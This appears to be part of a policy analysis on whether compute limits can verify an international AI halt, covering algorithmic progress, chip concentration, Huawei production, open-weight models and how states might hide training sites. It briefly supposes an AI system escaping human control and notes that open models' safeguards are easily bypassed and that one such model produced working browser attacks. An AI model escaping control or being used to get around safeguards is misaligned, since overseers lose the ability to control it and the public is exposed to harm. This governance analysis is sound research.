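Company insiders have given similar figures. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that r was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho warns that developers may tune their models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is, and that the estimates do not fully capture gains from the later stages of training.

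The highest figures may also exaggerate how fast a capability that nobody has built yet would come within reach. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Anson Ho cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with about 3% of the compute. This works only if somebody has already trained the larger model, which is what an agreement would try to prevent. However, distillation can't explain all of the progress, because Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models and still estimated a factor of 6.

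### From 29,000 chips to 16

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The number of years until N chips are enough for the same run is

t = ln(29,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln(r).

| Yearly improvement (r) | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | 1,000 | 290 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
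| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model threefold each year (r = 3), then about seven years from now a university laboratory could match today's 10^26 FLOP model using only 16 H100s, the number MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside monitored sites.

The starting figure of 10^26 FLOP is an assumption. If a dangerous model takes ten times as much, every date in the table will be ln(10) ÷ ln(r) years later, which is 2.1 years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training, and that half could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If a dangerous model takes that much and r = 3, it will be about six years, instead of three, before 1,000 H100s are enough. Premise 1 could therefore be true by a wide margin today and still become false within a decade.

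Better chips make the problem worse by reducing the cost of computing power and the space it takes up. They do not change the table, which counts computing power rather than physical chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the figure at 1.5. With r = 3 and the lower hardware figure, the cost of the chips for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. A capability that would have required 29,000 H100s, costing $900 million, in 2025 would require chips costing about $15 million three years later and $1 million after five years.

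This pace has a precedent. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost by a factor of about 3.8 each year. But classifying images is a narrow task, and the cost of training the general-purpose models that worry governments may not fall at the same rate.

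### Gains that may depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better recipe helps large and small developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that now underlie language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

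Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by less than a factor of two at any scale. Even after adding published estimates for methods they did not test, they could account for a total gain of less than 100 times at small scales. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, by extrapolating their results to the larger runs of 2023. They conclude that developers with a lot of compute have benefited more from new algorithms than developers with little.

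If new methods help more at larger scales, a small secret project would gain less from them than the leaders do. But the small runs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used only around 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 could finish in about three seconds. Monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement would begin at 10^22 FLOP, ten million times higher and close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. Their finding therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress among projects with a few hundred chips.

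Gundlach and colleagues' results matter more for what would happen under a cap on training. Much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from using the transformer at ever larger scales, rather than from a steady flow of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. For an agreement, the relevant progress is improvement over the methods that exist when states sign it. If nobody invented anything better than today's transformers, the compute needed for a given capability would stop falling, however fast it had fallen before. Gundlach and colleagues add that some inventions show their value only in large training runs, so a cap could also make them harder to discover.

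*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. If an agreement capped the size of runs, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in runs under the cap.

There is also direct evidence of progress at a fixed scale. Anson Ho compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an r of between 2 and 5. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP, between the two thresholds in MIRI's draft. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent improvement, and notes that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. A cap on training would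 probably slow the decline, but relying on the cap alone to stop it would be a large risk.

### Danger at a fixed level or at the frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leaders, reach higher performance with the compute it already has.

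Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower, both use equally good methods, and r = 3. After 4.2 years, methods are 100 times as efficient. The follower can now train the models that the leader could train at the start, but the leader can train models that would originally have taken 100 times its compute. The gap in compute between them has not narrowed, and in practice it has tended to widen, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

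If the members of an agreement mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, the level of ability that counts as dangerous rises as the best models improve. Concentrated compute could then protect the leaders for as long as they keep their share of chips and keep advancing. But other dangers, such as an AI system that escapes human control, may begin at a fixed level of ability. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would be just as useful for that purpose if somebody else had a better one. Each year of algorithmic progress would put these capabilities within reach of more states, and eventually of companies and individuals.

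Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could use its better models to find and repair software flaws before less capable models can exploit them. It would have until the follower catches up, which in the example takes 4.2 years at r = 3 and two years at r = 10. They are less hopeful about defence in biotechnology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one has helped to design. They also note that some specialised biological models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, or three days on one H100. Premise 1 is probably false for tools like these, and an agreement built around large clusters would not cover them.

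A halt removes the leaders' main protection, which is their continued advance. Pilz and colleagues describe how leaders stop pulling away and smaller developers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling beyond which further improvement is of little use. A treaty that caps capability would create such a ceiling deliberately. If the leader in the example stopped advancing, a follower with 1% of the compute that kept improving its methods in secret would catch up after 4.2 years. Plan A would preserve more of the lead, but it would also bring everyone's models closer to any fixed level of danger, so it depends on safety research being ready before models reach that level.

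### The enforcement task that fails first

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, examines how enforcement changes as dangerous projects get smaller. The members of an agreement have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips within the monitored system, and find undeclared existing chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. As the threshold falls, hidden sites can be smaller, which makes them harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings and leaves inspectors with more buildings to check. Chips in monitored buildings do not become much harder to watch, and as a last resort inspectors can have the whole site switched off. Tracking new chips also remains feasible because so few factories make them.

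Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the study they draw on, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed the ones below it. To find smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure comes from a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. They think inspectors could not entirely rule out that a determined government had hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

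In the earlier calculation, the project that needs 29,000 H100s today falls below the satellite limit within about one year at r = 3 and a year and a half at r = 2. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals whose training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Two would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, which takes 290,000 H100s for 100 days. Satellites could easily detect a violation at first, but at r = 3 the same capability would fall below the satellite limit in about three years. A third proposal would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, which take 2,900 H100s, and MIRI's would ban runs above 10^24, which take 290. These lower limits leave a wider margin of safety, but satellites could not enforce them even at the start.

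If members track all new chips, they have to search for undeclared ones mainly when the agreement begins. Any chips missed in that search become more dangerous as algorithms improve. A state with 1,000 hidden H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If it waited three years while r remained at 3, it could get the same result with a run of about 107 days. Some chips would fail in the meantime, but if half fail every three years, as assumed earlier, the stock shrinks by only a fifth each year while the compute required falls by two-thirds.

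### Lowering the thresholds

An agreement could lower its compute limits as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement so that members can change its thresholds after it takes effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (r = 3), a limit that bans a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP today would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to keep banning it. At r = 10, the limit would have to fall to 10^24 after two years and 10^22 after four.

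Each reduction brings more places under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of them do ordinary computing, but inspectors would have to confirm that. An agreement that began with deep inspection of a few large sites in two countries could end up needing access to small sites in most countries. Its members would then face the tradeoff between depth and breadth that the concentration of compute had let them avoid.

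The members would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit, but the best available estimates of r range from 2 to 50. If they based the schedule on r = 3 and the true figure were 10, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years. Overestimating r would ban harmless work and burden more countries than necessary. Members could instead test what models trained just below the limit can do, and lower it when the results are worrying. But either of the two leading states might veto a reduction that hurt its own companies.

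Lower limits also cannot work indefinitely. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough for dangerous training. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

### Limiting research

The alternative is to slow the improvement in algorithms itself. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments would probably need to limit some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general-purpose AI or undermines verification, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about sudden advances as well as gradual ones. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent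 to about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump of that size, a compute threshold that had been safe could become too high before the agreement's members had time to meet.

The formula shows how much a ban would have to achieve:

| Length of the halt | Highest r at which today's 10^26 FLOP capability still needs 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.24 | 1.96 | 4.5 |
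| 10 years | 1.11 | 1.40 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.46 |

To keep satellites useful for 20 years, members would have to slow algorithmic progress to about 5% a year. A five-year halt is much less demanding. If inspectors could reliably find clusters of 1,000 H100s, members could tolerate an r of almost 2.

A ban on publishing would be the mildest limit, and companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change jobs. A publication ban would therefore most slow outsiders who depend on open research, with little effect on a secret project run by one of the leaders.

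A ban on the research itself would go further than a limit on training, but it is harder to check. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors let medium-sized runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors could catch a state that used its discoveries at a declared site, but not a state that saved them for a hidden site. Barnett adds that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may be equally unwilling to open its classified research programmes, even if it has nothing to hide.

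How well such limits would work is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work the question of how much research bans would slow the decline. The limits would also be a separate reason to include more countries, because a country with no AI chips but many good computer scientists, which would matter little to an agreement on hardware, would matter a great deal to one on research.

### Buying time

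Even an agreement that cannot last may be worth having. If inspectors can reliably find clusters down to size N, and a dangerous project needs N0 chips at the start, the agreement buys roughly

ln(N0 ÷ N) ÷ ln(r) years.

Members can lengthen this period by starting before models become dangerous, finding smaller sites or slowing research. Learning to find clusters of 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000 would add 2.1 years at r = 3, but only one year at r = 10. Slowing research enough to cut r from 3 to 2 would lengthen the whole period by almost 60%.

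The value of the time depends on how the members use it. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection against dangerous capabilities depends on how much time passes between large developers discovering them and irresponsible developers obtaining them. Governments could use those years to strengthen defences or work on the safety of more advanced models. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want to be able to continue for decades. On the central estimates, compute limits alone could not sustain a halt that long. A ten-year plan faces a similar problem if the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, because at r = 3 one H100 would be enough to reach it by then.

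An agreement to buy time is also difficult to end. As the cluster needed for dangerous training shrinks, each member has more reason to suspect the others of running a secret project, much as the response window closes in Gan's model. If the members have no plan for what comes after the agreement, they may return to racing with far better methods and more chips than they had when they stopped.

### If AI systems do the research

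All these periods would be shorter if AI systems took over AI research. If automation doubles the pace of progress, every period in the 29,000-chip table halves. If progress starts at r = 3 and becomes five times as fast, the requirement falls from 29,000 H100s to 1,000 in about seven months.

Some acceleration may already be under way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed work that would normally take very high effort. This measures programmers' output, which may rise much faster than the rate of discovery.

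Tadepalli asks whether better AI could keep producing still better AI even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that the process must exceed to keep accelerating. AI must also learn to do new kinds of research fast enough that the tasks left to humans do not become a bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure that reflects how little can be concluded from the data and is not a forecast. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

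The model leaves out the compute researchers need to run experiments and train new models, which could be a serious obstacle. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, if the best algorithms pay off only at large scale, the compute available to developers will limit the gains from even a leap in algorithm quality. Another Epoch AI report argues that millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Anson Ho thinks these limits will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the number of H100s required would fall from 29,000 to 16 in about eight months, probably before a treaty's members could agree on a new threshold.

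Limits on large training runs could slow automated research by preventing large experiments. But Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If such a model can do useful research, a small group could use it to look for more efficient methods without starting any large run, and a ban on human research would do little to stop it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt development before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research. If members agreed to a halt later, they would have to monitor the models that chips run as well as the ones they train, including on clusters far too small to find by satellite.

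## Whether chips, models and training methods are spreading

Premise 5 could fail even if algorithms stopped improving. Chips may spread to more states, and a state with few chips can use a model someone else trained. So far the leading states have kept most of the chips, but finished models spread within months.

### Shares and quantities

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023. Over much of the same period, the five big American companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71%, while Epoch AI finds that the share of Chinese companies fell. The leading developers are growing faster than the market, with compute spending rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

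A bigger share for the leaders does not mean less compute for everyone else. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share outside the five companies fell from 37% to 29%. But if the total grew as fast as sales, it was about five times as large by the end, and the compute outside the five companies had grown by a factor of

(0.29 × 5.0) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 3.9.

Some of those other owners are also American. States other than the United States and China had 18% of compute at the end of 2025, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, their share would have to drop to just over 1% within three years for their compute to stay the same. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a dangerous project to a third each year, a constant share would support 7.5 times as many such projects each year as the year before.

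Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, though growth will slow because the industry cannot make enough EUV lithography machines. Developers have announced sites totalling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Malaysia, Japan and Australia expect sites of several hundred megawatts. Europe could reach 21 gigawatts, more than a third of it in France. Some of these projects will probably never be built.

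In this forecast, the United States has a little under 70% of compute in 2031, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. On the index used earlier, this is equivalent to two states with equal shares, compared with 1.9 now, so compute would be about as concentrated as it is today, but there would be far more of it. According to Epoch AI, one of the largest American data centres has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt site could perform 22 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The 11% outside the United States, China and Europe would be about 26 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is probably an underestimate, since newer chips do more work per watt.

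American companies may own many of these foreign sites, as they do today, and the US government could then set rules for them. But each host country would still decide whether to let inspectors in, and there would be more of them to persuade. An agreement to manage a race between the leaders could rely on compute being concentrated into the 2030s if the forecast is right, but an agreement that has to prevent every training run above a fixed size would need to cover more sites in more countries each year.

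### China's own chips

China is the only state outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Google's chips widen the gap, since its partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

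The main constraint on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which suits only some tasks. The table shows what Huawei could produce under different assumptions about memory, and how many 10^26 FLOP runs one year's chips could perform at once in 100 days.

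| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents a year | Compared with Nvidia | Runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% | 30 |
| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% | 4 |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% | 34 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% | 380 |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 | 410–620 |

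Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale in the fourth row implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion. The last column also favors Huawei, since it assumes that Huawei's chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that large Huawei clusters use 30% of their peak speed and make progress only 40% to 75% of the time, which would cut the number of runs by roughly half or more. Even so, a producer with 1% of Nvidia's output could exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP many times over.

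More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine features in several passes with older equipment. Epoch AI thinks that SMIC will be stuck with transistors about half as dense as TSMC's until at least 2030, and that Chinese-built EUV machines will probably not be ready before then.

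Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two layers of processor. It is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to use it in an AI chip in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools it needs, but the manufacturing is difficult. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized chips work, the same rate of defects would leave only 12% of full-sized AI chips working. A stack needs two working chips, so only about 1% of stacks (0.12 × 0.12) would work.

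In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman found that the gap between individual Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, but they expected China to stay at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. In later forecasts, the gap widens. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. The estimates differ partly because Blablová and Rahman compared calculations on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newest chips gain most on shorter ones.

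Arguments that China will catch up mostly concern the years after 2030, when it may have its own EUV machines and American developers may be short of electricity. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of the world's AI data centres, measured by power consumption, will rise from 11% to 15% by 2031. This measure overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Nobody can forecast chipmaking a decade ahead with much confidence, so an agreement that has to last until 2040 cannot safely rely on China still depending on foreign suppliers.

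Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, the largest Chinese site for which there are good estimates, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but about as much as the biggest one anywhere had in August 2024. In theory, it is enough for almost three training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days. Epoch projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

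Chinese developers have also begun to train large models without Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan reported that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model, which is well short of the best models, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan did not disclose the run's length or efficiency, but Cunningham estimates that it took about 10^25 FLOP and 33 days, and judges the claim feasible. Cunningham also calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about 49 days, compared with five days on the same number of top Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important runs, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete one run on Huawei hardware even with help from Huawei's engineers.

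These chips are not packaged in Taiwan, so an agreement that relied on counting new chips there would miss them. To count them, inspectors would need access to SMIC and to China's memory makers. That is easier to arrange while there are only a few such plants.

### Chips as the price of a deal

Compute is concentrated partly because of American policy. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to controls on memory and chipmaking machines, and other controls have restricted China's purchases of finished chips. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If Nvidia had been able to keep selling freely there, China's share of compute would probably be well above 10% today.

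This is awkward for an agreement that needs China's consent. Beijing might ask for an end to the controls in return for accepting inspections, and the deal would then spread out the compute whose concentration was supposed to make it easier to verify. China already seems to bargain over chips. When it refused to import the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, McGuire thought it was almost certainly trying to get better ones.

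In December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more new computing power than its own industry could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At about one H100-equivalent each, they would have raised China's total from about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 5 million. The 3 million H200s could perform about 100 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. McGuire opposes the sales, but the estimate uses the high end of the published forecasts for Huawei. On Epoch AI's later figures, 3 million H200s would be three times what Huawei could make in all of 2028 with Chinese memory. It is unclear how many H200s have reached the mainland, because some are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong.

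Selling China more chips would not necessarily mean an agreement needed more members. Suppose China's share of compute rose from 10% to 25% and America's fell from 72% to 57%. The index would rise from 1.9 equal states to 2.6, but the same two states would still have 82% of compute. The relationship between them would change more. In Gan's model, a follower with more compute catches up sooner, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Relaxing export controls could therefore make China more willing to accept inspections but also require those inspections to be more demanding.

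More countries could become involved if China sent some of the chips abroad. In 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and he attributes this to a shortage of chips. With millions more chips, Chinese companies could offer subsidised data centres to developing countries. Each would be another site to inspect, in a country indebted to China, one of the two main parties.

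Negotiators could limit these effects by releasing chips in stages, and only to declared data centres. Inspectors could count these chips on arrival, unlike smuggled ones. Legal sales might also slow China's progress towards an independent supply. Epoch AI points out that export controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and that their experience helps Huawei improve its software. However, China might keep funding its own chip industry whatever the United States sold it, because it could lose its imports if the deal collapsed.

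### Who gains from open-weight models

A state can also get capable AI without owning many chips or training its own models. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. These open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match scores that the best closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, combining many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not clearly narrowed.

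The lag in hacking ability may be somewhat longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. These tests cover only released models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased ones, so the full gap is larger.

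Most of the people who benefit from open models are users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and independent multi-step work that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. By contrast, it says, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1, released in January 2025. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

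Some users will do harm. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. Limits on chips would do little about this, since people may need only a handful to run the model.

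Open weights do not make their users frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the whole year. A downloaded model lets a state use abilities that others had some months ago, but does not provide the staff or hardware to develop a better one. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, however, the state may not need a better model.

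Most of the leading open models, including Kimi, GLM and Ergo, come from Chinese or American companies. The two governments could therefore agree to stop their companies publishing the weights of any model above a certain level, and that alone would cut off the most capable source for everyone else. China would give up more than the United States, because its companies rely more on open releases. The agreement would have to come before a dangerous model is released, because nobody could recall the copies.

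### Copying and improving a trained model

Developers can go beyond using a model and distill it, which means training another model on the better one's answers. In an early example that Anson Ho cites, this took about 3% of the original model's compute. At that ratio, copying a 10^26 FLOP model would take about 870 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000. The example involved a much simpler model than today's, so the saving for a frontier model could be smaller.

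Recent models offer only indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which about 1,700 H100s could perform in 100 days. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released half a year earlier. xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much, though that estimate is speculative. Distillation might explain some of the difference in compute, but so might better methods or waste in the larger run, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

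Distillation creates new developers who can approach the level of the model they copy, but to go further they need a better model to copy or a great deal of their own research. A halt at the frontier would therefore also slow these followers, after they had closed most of the gap. A company that sells access to its model can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but not once it has published the weights, because anyone can then generate as many answers as they like on their own chips.

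A developer can also start from an open model and improve it. Training begins with an expensive stage in which the model learns from trillions of words. In later stages, called post-training, it practises tasks and learns from feedback. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. DeepSeek also improved its smaller V4 model without changing its size or design. DeepSeek said the improved model beat a preview of the larger V4 model on several tests of coding and working independently.

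Z.ai and DeepSeek are experienced developers, so their success does not show that a newcomer could do as well. But a state that downloaded a strong base model could skip the initial training run, which requires the biggest cluster. An agreement that limited only that run would miss the training the state did afterward. To cover it, the agreement would have to count the operations that went into the base model as well as those the state added. A state that started from a model near the limit could then add very little.

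Even a developer that trains its own model may stay below the limit. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^26 reporting threshold that once applied to American companies. The figure is uncertain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much training data it used, and Cunningham assumes the amount was the same as for LongCat. The total is low because K3 uses only a small part of its network for each word. A limit based on older designs could exclude some of the models that negotiators worry about most.

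On the other hand, a developer needs more compute than the final training run uses. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the total, which also includes testing designs, training smaller versions and post-training. On that estimate, a programme built around a 10^26 FLOP run could require the equivalent of 29,000 H100s for 500 days. This makes it harder for a state with few chips to become a serious developer, though a state that copied a published design could skip many of the experiments.

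### Training across several sites

If developers could spread one training run over many data centres, a state would not need a single large site. In December 2025, China opened a network that links computing centres in 40 cities with more than 34,000 miles of optical fibre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, repeats its operators' claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That is weak evidence, and even if the claim is true, it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

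If the claim held for a large training run, three sites with 10,000 H100s each would do as much work as 29,400 at a single site, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Each site would be about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors could still look for the traffic between sites, because the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run, but they might have trouble recognising it on a network that also carried a lot of other data.

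Multi-site training would mainly help those who already have chips in several places. It could make a partnership of mid-sized states more practical, since France, Japan and Canada could contribute clusters without shipping hardware to a common site. It would not help a state that has no chips, and it does not let a state train one model on whatever mix of chips it can find. Cunningham notes that chips from different makers use different software, networks and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips.

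### More computing when a model runs

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question or by running many copies at once. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations the chips could perform, the usual measure of compute, grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and connections, which matter more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

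This shift favours those with the most chips, who can run the most copies of the best models. It would also help China somewhat. Cunningham estimates that one top Nvidia chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training but only three to five in running models. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current demand outside its free chat service. They would draw about 23 megawatts, so satellites could probably find a fleet of this size. But a government that wanted the same model only for its own researchers or armed forces would need far fewer chips.

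A state that runs someone else's model in this way is still a user. The line between using a model and developing one is less clear in post-training, where the model mostly produces possible answers for another program to score. Separate copies can do this with little communication between them, so the work can run on scattered clusters. It can also run almost as well on Huawei's chips as ordinary use does. An inspector who measures network traffic and power use could find it hard to distinguish from a company answering its customers' questions.
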